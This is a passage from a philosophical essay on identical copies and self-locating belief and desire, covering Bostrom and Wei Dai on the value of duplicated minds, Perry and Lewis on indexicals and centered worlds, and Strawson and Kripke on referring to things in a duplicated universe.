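Translating a goal between the two models is also a problem, and the direction of translation matters. We can match both Castor and Pollux to the single sphere. Someone who has a goal in the one-sphere model and adopts the two-sphere model can then value each unit of gold in Castor and Pollux as much as she valued each unit in the single sphere. The matching leaves her nothing to decide, and the rule still works if the spheres later come to differ.

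Going from two spheres to one, she has to merge two values into one. Suppose she valued gold in Castor at 3 per unit and gold in Pollux at 1. Gold in the single sphere could get the sum of these values (4), their average (2), or the larger one (3). The structure of the models doesn't favour any of these. Even if she valued all gold at 1, she would still have to choose between 2 and 1, which is the same dispute about the total.

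### Whether a second brain adds experience

The choice is harder to treat as a convention with minds, because someone may be in pain. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains that match down to their atoms, each of which would produce a certain experience if it existed alone. On the view he calls Duplication, the two brains together produce two identical experiences, and on the view he calls Unification, they produce only one. The number of persons is a separate question, since one person might have two matching experiences or two persons might share one.

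Bostrom defends Duplication. He imagines someone considering whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no moral reason against making it. He finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere. In an infinite universe, where every possible brain state would almost certainly exist already, Unification would imply that nobody can cause any pain.

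In an email discussion of the paper, Bruno (2008) called the argument from infinite universes "wishful thinking". The number of experiences does not usually depend on what would be convenient for ethics. Bostrom would reply that the claim gets part of its meaning from its moral implications, so they are fair evidence about it. But that reply makes it harder for him to say that a person who gives no moral weight to copies is wrong about the facts.

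His argument from evidence avoids this problem. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, a faint glow left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 kelvin. If the universe is large enough to contain every possible human experience, some observers read 3.1 because their instruments are faulty or they are deluded. If copies count separately, these observers are a tiny minority, and a reading of 2.7 is good evidence that the temperature is 2.7. But if each distinct experience exists only once, Bostrom argues, readings of 3.1 should be about as common as readings of 2.7 whatever the true temperature, so measurements would be very weak evidence of it.

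Bostrom adds that Unification makes a person's experience depend on events in distant galaxies. Her brain might begin to produce an experience at 10.32 tonight, when it happens to enter a state no other brain is ever in, and stop at 10.34.

Arnold Zuboff argued for Unification as part of a case that all conscious life is a single person. He imagined identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. A surgeon swaps a small part of one for the matching part of the other, and repeats this until all the matter has changed ends. If you are one of the brains, you seem not to cross the table at any step, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that the thought experiment may be a puzzle about personal identity but does not threaten Duplication, because at every step there are two lumps of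 brain matter, each with its own experience, however we label them.

Bostrom also asks when a second experience would begin. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines one made of copper wires. An engineer divides every wire lengthwise, first with an imaginary plane that no current happens to cross, then with a thin sheet of insulation, and finally by moving the halves far apart. The plane has no effect, and moving the halves only separates parts that already work independently, so the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in. Before then, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the block through the lower half. The insulation prevents this. Bostrom's criterion resembles the chalk test, because the number of minds depends on what would happen if something disturbed only one half.

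Independence comes in degrees, whereas a chalk mark is either there or not. The engineer might insert a leaky insulator that lets each signal through with a certain probability. If the probability is one, there is a single computer, and if it is zero, there are two. Bostrom argues that in some of the cases in between, the number of identical experiences is not a whole number. A goal about total experience can use a fractional count, but the fraction makes no difference to someone who wants only that the experience exist at least once.

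### A hundred copies and a gamble

Wei Dai's online post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* presents a case that points the other way. You learn that you and all other humans live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in different parts of the universe. The copies do not influence each other but stay in step because they began with the same code and data. The organisation that runs them has almost no money left. It can keep one copy running until the universe ends and shut down the other 99, or stake its remaining money on a fair gamble at odds of 99 to 1. Winning would let it keep all 100 copies running, and losing would force it to shut them all down.

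The average number of surviving copies is one either way, so a utilitarian who adds up the value of each copy is indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one copy for certain and guesses that most people would too. He uses "identical copy immortality" for the intuition that losing copies does not matter much as long as one lives on. He sees the same intuition in the low value people place on a universe that a misguided AI has filled with copies of one blissful mind.

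Someone who prefers to keep one copy for certain may still think that extra copies are almost as valuable as the first. Let the first surviving copy be worth 1 and each further copy be worth *d*, where *d* is 0 if extra copies add nothing and 1 if they count in full. Keeping one copy is worth 1. The gamble, a 1% chance of saving all 100, is worth 0.01 × (1 + 99*d*), which is less than 1 whenever *d* is less than 1. If *d* is 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.901. Refusing a gamble with better odds would be stronger evidence that someone puts little value on extra copies. A person who refused an even chance of saving everyone would have to value each extra copy at less than 1/99 of the first.

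A commenter on the post who counts copies in full changes the case so that somebody else is certain to keep another 50 copies running. Indifference then looks more reasonable, and the formula supports it, because both options are worth 1 + 50*d* for any *d*. On this way of valuing copies, the preference for the certain copy came entirely from the risk that nobody would survive. The commenter concludes that indifference in the original case is counterintuitive but not wrong.

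Other commenters think that exact copies should count for less. One compares them to books, and doubts that two copies of a book matter twice as much as one copy of a different, equally good book. If there were nine identical Bobs and one Alice, and eight people had to die, this commenter would save Alice and one Bob rather than choose at random. The example also shows that an average can depend on whether duplicates count separately when only some people have them. With each Bob's happiness at 10 and Alice's at 0, the average is 9 if the Bobs count separately and 5 if they count as one.

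These views are compatible with Duplication, as a question Dai himself asks in the comments suggests. A person may think that two identical streams of experience exist and still deny that two are twice as valuable as one. But if she discounts extra copies, she has to decide whether to discount their pain too. Suppose the choice is between one copy certainly suffering torment and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 will. Under the same discount, the gamble is less bad for every *d* below 1. Someone who finds the options equally bad is counting tormented copies in full, and needs a reason to count happy ones differently. Perhaps there is one, but Bostrom's example of the copied brain in pain and Dai's example of the simulations rest on intuitions that are hard to reconcile.

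Another comment compares Dai's options by two standards. The chance that "my simulation" survives is 1 per cent either way, while the chance that some copy survives is 100 per cent if one copy is kept for certain and 1 per cent with the gamble. The certain option is therefore equal by the first standard and much better by the second. But the comparison assumes that each person in the hundred simulations can mean a different simulation by "my simulation", although they all have the same thought at the same step of the same program.

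## Wants about oneself: centered worlds and the two gods

Each person in Dai's hundred simulations can think "I want my simulation to survive", but any description of the outcome he wants would fit his ninety-nine copies equally well. Copies make this problem easier to see, but philosophers argued in the 1970s that even a complete description of a world where no two people are alike leaves out some of what people believe and want about themselves.

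### The shopper, the professor and the hiker

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, asks what changed when he realised that he was the shopper whose torn sack of sugar was making a mess. He came to believe "I am making a mess", which explains why he looked in his own cart. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain this only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and the belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would explain it just as well if he believed that he was de Gaulle. Perry calls "I" an essential indexical because the explanation fails if "I" is replaced with any other way of referring to himself.

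Words like "now" and "this" can be essential too. A professor wants to be on time for a meeting and has believed for hours that it starts at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office, and he gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now. A man who wrote a hiker's guidebook to a wilderness is lost there beside a lake. He knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake but stays where he is until he believes "That is Gilmore Lake". Two lost campers could believe every sentence in the same guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

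These cases are a problem for the view that believing something is a relation to a proposition, which is true or false for everyone alike. Perry considers several repairs, including treating "I" as short for a description that he alone fits, such as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. But believing that this philosopher is making a mess would not make him look in his cart unless he believed that he was the philosopher. If he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different shop, the description would be wrong, but he would still be right that he was making a mess. The repair would also fail for perfect twins, who fit all the same descriptions.

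A de re belief about himself would not be enough either. Suppose the supermarket had mirrors at the ends of the aisle, and Perry saw himself in one without realising it. He would believe of the man in the mirror that he was making a mess, and would speed up to catch him. Nor is it enough to let propositions be true for some people and false for others. "I am making a mess" would then be true for Perry and false for a tidier shopper, but she could also believe that it is true for Perry, and she would have no reason to look in her cart.

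Perry's own solution separates the state a believer is in from what he believes by being in it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, which is why we expect all of them to check their carts, but each believes something about a different person. Anybody can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state. If wants work the same way, the man and his twin are in the same state when each thinks "I want to be rich", but each wants wealth for a different person.

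### Wanting to have a property

Lewis built a theory of both belief and desire on such cases. One, taken from Perry, concerns Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford University library. Lingens finds a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he will not know who or where he is until he is ready to say that he is Lingens and that this is aisle five on floor six.

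Lewis takes a proposition to be the set of possible worlds where it is true, so each fact that Lingens learns from a book rules out some worlds. But he may know what kind of world he lives in and still not know where in it he is. He can work out who he is if he also sees his surroundings, and the books convince him that Lingens is the only person in the world whose situation looks like the one he sees.

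Lewis proposes that the objects of beliefs and desires are properties, and he takes a property to be the set of all possible beings that have it. Every proposition has a matching property. For example, the proposition that a certain glue dissolves in acetone matches the property of living in a world where it does. Either everyone in a given world has this property or nobody does. The property of being on floor six can belong to some people in a world and not to others, so no proposition matches it. Properties can therefore do everything that propositions do in a theory of belief, and more. To believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, and to want something is to want to have a property.

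Lewis compares a crusader who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery to a snob who would like to live in a better part of town. Both want a better location, the crusader among possible worlds and the snob within one. The man who wants to be rich is like the snob, since he wants a better position within a world.

Perry and Lewis disagree about what people in the same state have in common. Perry imagined a madman called Heimson who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson's head may match Hume's in every way relevant to this belief. Perry says that they believe different things, because one belief is about Heimson and the other is about Hume. Lewis says that they believe the same thing, since each ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, and that Hume is right because he has it. He argues that we assign objects to beliefs to explain how states of the head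 cause behaviour, so people whose heads match should have the same beliefs. He grants that Perry's scheme works as well as his own and objects only that it is more complicated. Lewis's theory implies that the twins both want exactly the same thing, to be rich, although one of them can get it without the other.

Some wants fit this theory badly. Turner considers Sadsack, who wants not to exist. Nobody in any world has the property of not existing, so it seems that no world could satisfy him. Wishing for world peace raises a similar difficulty, because the wish should count in favour of peaceful worlds where the wisher does not exist. Turner's remedy is to combine the person and the property into a proposition, then ask whether that proposition is true of a world considered from outside. The proposition that Sadsack does not exist is true of many worlds, so many worlds satisfy him.

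### The cat who wants to be on the roof

Lewis credits W. V. Quine with an earlier account of desire very close to his own. In Quine's example, a cat fleeing a dog wants to get onto a roof. We might say the cat wants the class of possible worlds in which he is on the roof and fears the class in which the dog has him. But some worlds contain one cat like him on a roof like this one and another cat like him in the dog's jaws. If either could be him, such a world belongs both to the class he wants and to the class he fears.

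Quine suggested marking a point in each world. A centered world, in this version, is a possible world together with a point in space and time. It is centered on a cat if the point is the center of gravity of the cat's pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. The cat wants the worlds centered on a cat safely on a roof and fears those centered on a cat in a dog's jaws. The awkward world belongs to the wanted class with one center and to the feared class with another, but no centered world belongs to both.

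Quine eventually preferred a different theory. Lewis points out that a class of centered worlds corresponds to a property, so centering the worlds amounts to his own proposal. He adds that it may be better to mark an inhabitant of the world than a point in it, in case two cats can be in the same place at once.

Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, compares a centered world to a map with an arrow that says "you are here", and asks what the arrow picks out. A point in space and time is not enough if two individuals can share it. A person and a time are not enough for a time traveller who visits his younger self, because that person is then in two situations at the same time. More generally, two individuals can share any list of features that is not exhaustive. Liao proposes either using an exhaustive list or treating the marking of a centre as basic rather than explaining it by features,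 and he argues that Lewis was committed to treating it as basic. Anyone who uses only qualitative features seems to need this second solution for perfect twins, since even an exhaustive list of those features fits both twins.

### Two gods who know everything about their world

Lingens has unread books, so he might merely lack facts. To rule this out, Lewis imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, and therefore know every proposition true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally perfectly, so neither can tell where he is viewing it from. If the manna god found out, he would know more, but he would not know any more propositions. He would correctly ascribe to himself the property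 of living on the tallest mountain, which the other god lacks.

These gods are not duplicates. They live on different mountains and throw different things, so no symmetry of their world exchanges them, and "the god who throws down manna" fits only one. A messenger could end that god's ignorance by telling him "You are the one who throws down manna". Each god's place in the world has its own description, but neither god knows which place is his.

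Lewis uses the gods again to show that some wants are not wants for the world to be a certain way. Suppose the gods like their world so much that they want to live in exactly that world. They then want every proposition that is true there to be true and every other proposition to be false. But neither cares much which god he is. If one of them did want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have an additional want, but not a want for another proposition to be true, because he already has a preference about every proposition.

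Lingens also has wants of this kind. In some possible worlds, several people lost in libraries have every property that he ascribes to himself, and one of them gets out while another does not. Whether Lingens would like to live in such a world depends on which of them he would be.

The same is true of a person's place in time. When Lewis wrote, he was looking forward to the evening when he would be done with that year's graduate admissions. He wanted to be at a time after the chore had ended. He already knew it would end that evening, so his relief then would not come from learning what sort of world he lived in.

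### Two lost men and eight cases

Wants also have to guide choices, and Lewis shows how by giving Lingens a choice to make. Lingens has worked out that he is one of two amnesiacs. One is on the sixth floor at Stanford and must go down to get out. The other is on one of the lower floors of the stacks in Widener, a library about 3,000 miles away, and must go up. Each man will go up or down, so there are four sorts of world, and Lingens could be either man in each. The table below has one row for each sort of world, with Lewis's case numbers in brackets.

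| What the two men do | Lingens is the Stanford man | Lingens is the Widener man |
|---|---|---|
| Both go down | Good (1) | Bad (3) |
| Stanford man up, Widener man down | Bad (2) | Bad (4) |
| Stanford man down, Widener man up | Good (5) | Good (7) |
| Both go up | Bad (6) | Good (8) |

Lingens will be in case 1, 3, 4 or 5 if he goes down, and in case 2, 6, 7 or 8 if he goes up. Cases 1 and 3 belong to the same world, but one is good for him and the other is bad. A utility function over worlds has to give both the same number, so it cannot represent what he wants.

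In the usual theory of rational choice, an agent assigns a probability and a utility to each possible world and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Lewis keeps the theory but replaces the worlds with centered worlds. Suppose a good case has utility 1 for Lingens and a bad case 0, and he gives probability *p* to being the Stanford man. (How he should set *p* without evidence either way is a separate question.) If he is the Stanford man and goes down, he is in case 1 or 5, both good. If he is the Widener man and goes down, he is in case 3 or 4, both bad. Going down therefore has expected utility *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, and by the same reasoning going up has expected utility 1 − *p*. He should go down if he thinks he is more likely to be at Stanford than at Widener, whatever the other man does.

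Lingens would make the same choice if he cared equally about both men, because his own steps affect only his own escape. But suppose he could send a guide to one of the libraries, and only the man who met the guide would get out. Someone who cared only about the number of escapes would be indifferent between the libraries. If Lingens cares about his own escape and is 90 per cent sure that he is the Stanford man, sending the guide to Stanford is worth 0.9 to him and to Widener 0.1. If he learned that he was in Widener, he would want the guide to go there instead, and his goal would not have changed, so he does not favour the man at Stanford as such.

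### Whether such gods are possible

A haecceitist can object that the gods do not know every proposition. Suppose their world, W, has a qualitative copy, V, in which the gods have traded places. If the manna god does not know which mountain he is on, he does not know whether he lives in W or in V. In that case, he does not know an ordinary proposition, the one he would express with "I am on the tallest mountain", which is true in W and false in V.

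Lewis replies by granting that there are two such worlds and supposing that the god knows he lives in W. There are still two mountains in W, and the god does not know which one he is on. He knows the proposition that he would express with "I am on the tallest mountain", because it is true in W and he knows everything true in W. But he does not know that his words express this proposition. If he were the god on the coldest mountain, the same words would express a different proposition, which he knows to be false. He therefore cannot tell whether his sentence is true.

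Robert Stalnaker denies that a god could be in this position. As *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* explains his view, anyone who does not know who he is also does not know which world is actual, so gods who knew their world completely would know which gods they were. Stalnaker uses centered worlds to describe a believer's state, but in each world that a person thinks may be actual, he can take himself to be only one inhabitant. Lingens may think that he is Lingens in one world and Perry in another, but not that he might be either one in the same world. What he believes is then an ordinary proposition. On this view, cases 1 and 3 in the table would have to belong to different worlds, because Lingens might be in either.

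Stalnaker also argues that Lewis's theory would make communication impossible. If John believes that he is hungry by ascribing hunger to himself, and he passes the same content on to Mary, she would come to believe that she herself is hungry. Defending Lewis, Andy Egan and Sarah Moss suggest that John asserts a related ordinary proposition rather than what he believes. Dilip Ninan, also defending Lewis, suggests that John does assert what he believes, and that Mary grasps a related content of her own when she understands him. Both answers explain communication, though in a more complicated way.

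Stalnaker's view has a technical difficulty of its own, according to *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*. If names just stand for their bearers, his models break some principles about knowledge and belief that he accepts, such as the principle that anyone who knows something knows that he knows it. Treating names as descriptions saves the principles but causes further problems. According to the same paper, the two gods are plausibly impossible, whereas Lewis thinks that their predicament is surely possible. Lewis's explanation of their ignorance gives his view some support, because a god who saw everything equally well from everywhere would lack the perceptual clue that Lingens needed.

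### Whether "I" raises a special problem

Other critics accept the examples but doubt that they show much. Stokke separates two claims that philosophers have based on these examples. Essentialism is the claim that intentional action requires thoughts about oneself as oneself. Exceptionalism is the claim that such thoughts require a departure from the orthodox account of beliefs and desires. One could accept either claim and reject the other.

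Ruth Millikan was an early sceptic. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), she denied that a person acting on something must in general take account of the relation between an indexical and the thing it refers to. Cappelen and Dever (2013), in *The Inessential Indexical*, developed an account of action that does without indexical thoughts. Tomis Kapitan, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates this account with a fax machine. To operate the machine, a person has to represent the buttons and their positions in space, but she need not think about herself. On this account, each agent has an inventory of actions she can perform, and an intention leads to behaviour if its content matches an action in the inventory. The agent does not have to notice the match or think of the action as hers.

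Kapitan agrees that many actions need no thought with "I" in it. But he argues that the person at the fax machine can find the buttons only by perceiving their direction and distance from herself, and that people who deliberate do seem to need thoughts with "I" in them. When Margo decides to play tennis, she intends to play it herself, not merely that some tennis take place, and it would be strange to say she intended to perform somebody else's action. This is a good reply about deliberate choice, though Kapitan concedes that the messy shopper's lesson does not extend to everything people do on purpose.

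The case against Exceptionalism relies on an older problem, Frege's puzzle. A rational person can believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is, although both are names for Venus. Replacing one name with another for the same thing can therefore turn a true report of someone's belief into a false one, or spoil an explanation of what the person did. Cappelen and Dever think Perry showed only that "I" is subject to the same effect, and they regard the two gods as another instance of the puzzle. Magidor calls the contrary view "the myth of the de se" and aims her criticism mainly at Lewis's move from worlds to centered worlds. Morgan (2023) explains the sceptics' position with an analogy. Mammals native to Wyoming or France have important things in common, such as warm blood, but only because all mammals have them. On the sceptics' view, thoughts about oneself likewise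 have important things in common only because all thoughts have them.

Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, gives the sceptics one of their better examples. Lewis argued that sets of worlds cannot capture Heimson's belief, because there are no possible worlds in which Heimson is Hume. But Heimson's loyal wife may also believe that Heimson is Hume, and her belief raises the same problem even though it isn't about herself. Lewis could concede something here, since his argument was only against propositions understood as sets of worlds. A theory that distinguishes more finely between propositions can say that the gods do not know all of them.

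Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, explains what he meant in 1979 and still maintains that there are essential indexicals in that sense. Ninan thinks that many of the usual arguments fail but that thoughts about oneself do raise a distinctive problem. Philosophers expect the content of an attitude both to help explain action and to show when people agree, and Ninan argues that no single content can do both. Suppose a couple reach a lifeboat with one seat left, and both want the husband to have it. They agree, but he climbs in and she stands back. If instead each thinks "I want the seat", the same kind of thought moves them both to act, but they are in conflict. Frege's puzzle alone does not seem to produce this pattern, in which people who want the same outcome have to do different things.

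The twins add another difficulty for the sceptics. In ordinary versions of Frege's puzzle, the thinker can usually tell the two ways of thinking apart by description, such as "the star I see in the evening" and "the star I see in the morning". In a symmetric universe, every description a man can give of himself also fits his twin, even if he knows every qualitative fact. If the sceptics treat his "I" like a name, they need an account of names that does not depend on descriptions.

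### Two gods exactly alike

Lewis's gods differ, but the differences are easy to remove. Suppose the mountains are equally tall and equally cold, both gods throw down manna, and a half turn of the whole world would carry each god onto the other. Each god still knows exactly which world he lives in. He can now also work out all of his own qualitative properties, because he knows that he is one of the two gods and that they share all of these properties. He is no longer ignorant of whether he throws manna or thunderbolts, since both gods throw manna.

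If either god still wonders which god he is, it is hard to say what he is wondering about. Lewis counts any set of possible beings as a property, so one god has a property that the other lacks, membership in the set that contains only him. But Lewis also holds that beings whose heads match have the same beliefs. If one god ascribed this property to himself, the other would too, and would be wrong. On Stalnaker's view, a god who wonders must have two worlds in mind. These worlds would match in every qualitative respect, so they could differ only in which god was where. A defender of Stalnaker who rejects haecceitism should say that there is nothing to wonder about.

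In the symmetric case, wanting to be one god rather than the other is equally hard to make sense of. The manna god in Lewis's story could want the tallest mountain because of something about it, such as the view. In the symmetric case, any reason to want one god's position is also a reason to want the other's. Each god can want to be himself, but they share that want, and it is already satisfied for both.

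Wants about what happens next are easier to make sense of. Suppose that one of the gods' mountains is about to be destroyed, along with the god on it, and that chance will decide which. Both gods want the same property, survival, but only one of them will have it, just as only one of the twins may get rich. The survivor's life will differ qualitatively from the victim's, so we can easily describe the centered worlds in which a god gets what he wants. A person with an exact duplicate can therefore prefer some fates to others even if he has no reason to prefer one of two matching positions.

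In his example of the globes Castor and Pollux, Adams argued that there are two possible futures because being annihilated differs from somebody else being annihilated. But if people can want a position within a world, a single future in which one globe ceases to exist would be enough to explain the concern of the person on Castor. That future contains two positions, and he wants only one of them. Haecceitism may still be true, but his concern for himself does not require it.

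One want does seem to require haecceitism. Suppose one of the matching gods wishes, like Sadsack, that he had never existed, and that the other god had existed alone. A world can't be centered on someone who doesn't exist in it. Turner's remedy is to ask whether, in the world with one god, the god who made the wish does not exist. Haecceitists can say that this depends on which god is left. For everyone else, there is only one such world, and its god resembles both of the original gods equally. The other god has made the same wish, and nothing about that world makes it satisfy one of them rather than the other.

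## Pointing at oneself in a duplicated world

The two matching gods share every description, but either can touch his own chest and say "this one", which seems to pick him out where descriptions fail. P. F. Strawson, who invented the chessboard universe that Hacking redescribed, argued in *Individuals* (1959) that all reference to particular things ultimately depends on something like this gesture. His argument relies on the possibility that the universe contains duplicates.

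### Strawson's argument

Strawson asks how a speaker can get a hearer to know which particular thing he is talking about, which Strawson calls identifying the thing. Latta, in *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, notes that Strawson later uses the same word for solitary thought. This matters for goals, because a man can want something without telling anyone. The argument has six steps:

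1. If the thing is in view, the speaker can point at it and say "that one". Strawson calls this demonstrative identification. The speaker and hearer perceive the same scene, so nothing outside it can be what he means.
2. If the thing is out of view, the speaker has to use a name or a description, and a name works only if he can back it up with a description.
3. Any description in general terms, however long, could fit more than one thing. A distant region of the universe might reproduce everything the speaker knows about this one, a possibility known as massive reduplication.
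4. A general description alone therefore never guarantees that speaker and hearer have one particular thing in mind.
5. A description can also relate the absent thing to something the speaker can point at, and a distant duplicate does not stand in that relation.
6. Identifying an absent thing therefore depends on pointing at something else.

*Transcendental response* (2022), a handout for a metaphysics course, illustrates the third and fifth steps with the composer Gustav Mahler. A speaker might think of him as the Austrian who wrote a certain Sixth Symphony, married Alma and died in 1911. A man on the far side of the universe could fit this description. But if the speaker is listening to the symphony, he can think of Mahler as the author of the music now playing. The distant composer may have written identical music, but he did not write what the speaker is hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia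 of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* gives a shorter example, "the author of this page".

Strawson thinks this method works for everything in space and time. *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound* (Bayne 2005) quotes a passage in which he grants that the universe "might be repetitive in various ways". But by pointing, speaker and hearer can agree on a reference point and on directions from it, and every other thing then has its own relation to that point. Muller's remark that one can put the origin of coordinates at either sphere is not a problem for an inhabitant, who can put it where he stands. The man in the twin universe can refer to his twin as the man so many light years "that way", and his twin, pointing the opposite way, refers to him with the same words.

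### Does anyone need a guarantee?

Some general descriptions can never fit two things. Bayne gives Strawson's example "the first dog born at sea", which uses no names or pointing. Strawson replies that a speaker who cannot connect this dog with his own surroundings has no grounds, apart from general probability, for thinking that any dog fits. Two dogs might have been born at sea at the same moment, with none before them. Adding details makes a tie less likely, but it also makes it more likely that no dog fits. In a symmetric universe, a general description that fits one twin also fits the other, so a description that can fit only one thing fits neither.

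One could also accept the third step but ask why a speaker needs a guarantee. If only one man in the universe wrote that symphony, "the composer of the Sixth Symphony" refers to him, and the mere possibility of another composer does not change that. According to the handout, Strawson concedes that speakers can usually manage without a guarantee in practice, but thinks this leaves unexplained why such imperfect knowledge so often settles whom they mean. He explains this by saying that people must accept a single framework of space and time in which each thing has its own location. The handout points out that he doesn't deduce this, but claims that our thought about particular things depends on it.

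Another defence of the argument is that people ordinarily know they are referring to one man when they talk about Mahler, even though nobody knows that the universe contains no matching composer. If their reference depended on a general description that only he fitted, they could not be sure of having referred to anyone. A critic may reply that knowledge does not require ruling out every remote possibility. I can know whom I married, for example, without ruling out an undetectable twin. This reply seems right in ordinary life, but it doesn't help a man who has already learned that his twin exists.

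The handout concludes that pointing apparently has to come with descriptions. In its example, a listener says that Mahler wrote the Sixth Symphony, "which is that music now playing", but the orchestra is playing it so badly that what he hears matches a piece by someone else. He still seems to be referring to Mahler, because he was thinking of the piece under a description.

However, the words that accompany a gesture do a different job from the gesture. If the twins each look at a table and think "that blue cup", the words "blue cup" narrow down the objects on the table in the same way for both. The twins think about different cups because they are looking at different tables. A general description could not single out one of the tables, because the two match.

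### Names and their histories

Strawson's second step, that a name must be backed by a description, has met the most influential opposition. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, argues that the descriptions people associate with a name often fit the wrong person. For example, many people know of the mathematician Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic, which Dedekind had discovered first. If "Peano" meant whoever discovered the axioms, these people would be talking about Dedekind. Kripke says they are talking about Peano and have a false belief about him.

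He proposes instead that someone first gives a thing its name, in what he calls an initial baptism. Other people pick up the name, each intending to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. A man who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman in the market place can refer to Feynman because a chain of speakers connects them. He can do so even if he could not tell Feynman apart from another famous physicist and has forgotten who mentioned him.

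Strawson had made a similar suggestion in a footnote, saying that one speaker's reference can borrow its credentials from another's. Kripke objects that this version requires the speaker to know where he got the name. He imagines someone who heard "Cicero" from people who used it for the Roman orator, but who later thinks he heard it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. If the speaker meant "the man Jones calls Cicero", he would be talking about the spy. Kripke holds that he is talking about the orator, because the actual chain determines the reference, whatever the speaker believes about it.

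Such chains can distinguish duplicates. In a doubled universe there are two Feynmans, and the man's use of the name leads back to the one on his own side. He doesn't need to point, or even know that there is a chain. But the chain has to begin with a baptism, and if the person who chose the name used only a general description, it would fit both duplicates. Chrisley's *Singular Terms and Reference* recounts how the philosopher Gareth Evans introduced "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip. If two matching people invented it in the two halves of the universe, "Julius" names neither. So on Kripke's picture, later speakers don't have to place Feynman in their own surroundings, but somebody must have had contact with him.

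According to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality*, Lewis defended descriptions against Kripke by letting them mention the causal relations between a name's tokens and things in the world. A token is a particular occurrence of a word or thought. The description might be "the man at the far end of the chain that leads to this use of 'Feynman'". In a doubled universe, this description picks out one man only because it contains the word "this". A general description of the use would fit the other twin's use as well.

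Some causal chains do not carry reference, so Kripke does not claim to have a complete theory. Children's use of "Santa Claus" may lead back to a real saint, but they are probably not talking about him, and a man who names his aardvark "Napoleon" is not referring to the emperor. Kripke says the right conditions would be complicated and does not try to state them.

### Wanting something for this child

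Lewis's account of attitudes towards particular things explains how two people with matching heads can care about different children. It relies on relations of acquaintance, which can reliably convey information, as seeing someone does. Ninan's *Self-Location and Other-Location* explains the account with Quine's example of Ralph. Ralph has seen a man in a brown hat acting suspiciously and believes that this man is a spy. He has also seen a grey-haired man on the beach, whom he knows to be the mayor, Ortcutt, and believes not to be a spy. Ralph doesn't realize that they are the same man.

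On Lewis's account, Ralph believes *relative to a relation R* that Ortcutt is a spy if two conditions hold:

- Ralph stands in *R* to Ortcutt and to nobody else.
- Ralph believes, about himself, that the person to whom he stands in *R* is a spy.

Both conditions hold if *R* is seeing someone in a brown hat, but the second fails if *R* is seeing a grey-haired man on the beach. Ralph's beliefs are about the same man, but they do not contradict each other, because he is related to that man in two ways.

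Now suppose that each twin has a daughter called Emma and is watching her climb a tree. Each thinks "I want this child to be safe". If we apply the same account to wanting, the second condition is the same for both men, since each wants the child he is watching to be safe. The first condition gives different results, because they are watching different girls. Lewis accepted this consequence for beliefs. He held that what a person ascribes to himself is "in the head", whereas a belief about a particular thing also depends on how the believer is related to it. Putnam (1973) used an imagined planet almost exactly like Earth to argue for a related conclusion about words, that no notion of meaning can both depend only on a speaker's state of mind and settle what her words apply to.

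The account picks out one girl for each father because it starts from the father, who is watching only one girl even if many others are like Emma. *Individuation by acquaintance and by stipulation* (Lewis 1983) argues that identifying others by acquaintance requires first identifying the subject, which we can't do by acquaintance or description. Centered worlds avoid this problem because each comes with its subject already marked. A belief about oneself is then the special case in which *R* is identity. Everyone is identical only to himself, so *R* can't pick out a duplicate.

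A person can also point at himself without knowing it, as Perry might have done in a supermarket with mirrors. For a twin, this mistake can be hard to correct. Suppose the twins are in adjoining rooms, and each has a screen that shows either himself or the other man. If one of them says "I want that man to be rich", he is talking about whichever man his screen shows. He can't find out which man that is by waving, because his twin waves too. If he says "I want to be rich" instead, he can't be referring to his twin by mistake.

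Ninan finds a problem with extending Lewis's account to imagining and wishing. Ralph can look at the man in the brown hat and imagine never having seen him. On the natural extension, Ralph would have to imagine a situation where he is seeing a man in a brown hat whom he has never seen, which is impossible. The same problem arises if a father wishes, for Emma's sake, that she had grown up without ever meeting him.

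Ninan's solution is to mark several individuals in each imagined world, one for Ralph himself and one for each person he is acquainted with. A scenario can then include a man he knows even if Ralph has never seen him in that scenario. Likewise for goals, seeing Emma settles which child the father cares about, but he can then judge outcomes by how the marked child fares, even outcomes in which they never meet.

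### The swapped sleepers

When a man thinks "I want to be rich", several things could make his goal about him. The token thought is his, its causes lie in his life, and he would use his own eyes and hands to carry out the goal. Ordinarily these all pick out the same person, so nobody has to choose between them.

David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* ties indexicals to a context that has an agent, a place and a time. The simplest rule is that each token of "I" refers to the man who thinks or says it. This rule is completely general and holds for both twins, so a person can accept it without being a haecceitist.

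Suppose one night someone carries each twin, asleep, to the other's bed. The two journeys match, so the universe stays symmetric. Each man wakes in a room exactly like his own, and the girl at breakfast is exactly like his daughter. Neither man could discover the swap by looking around or questioning anyone at home.

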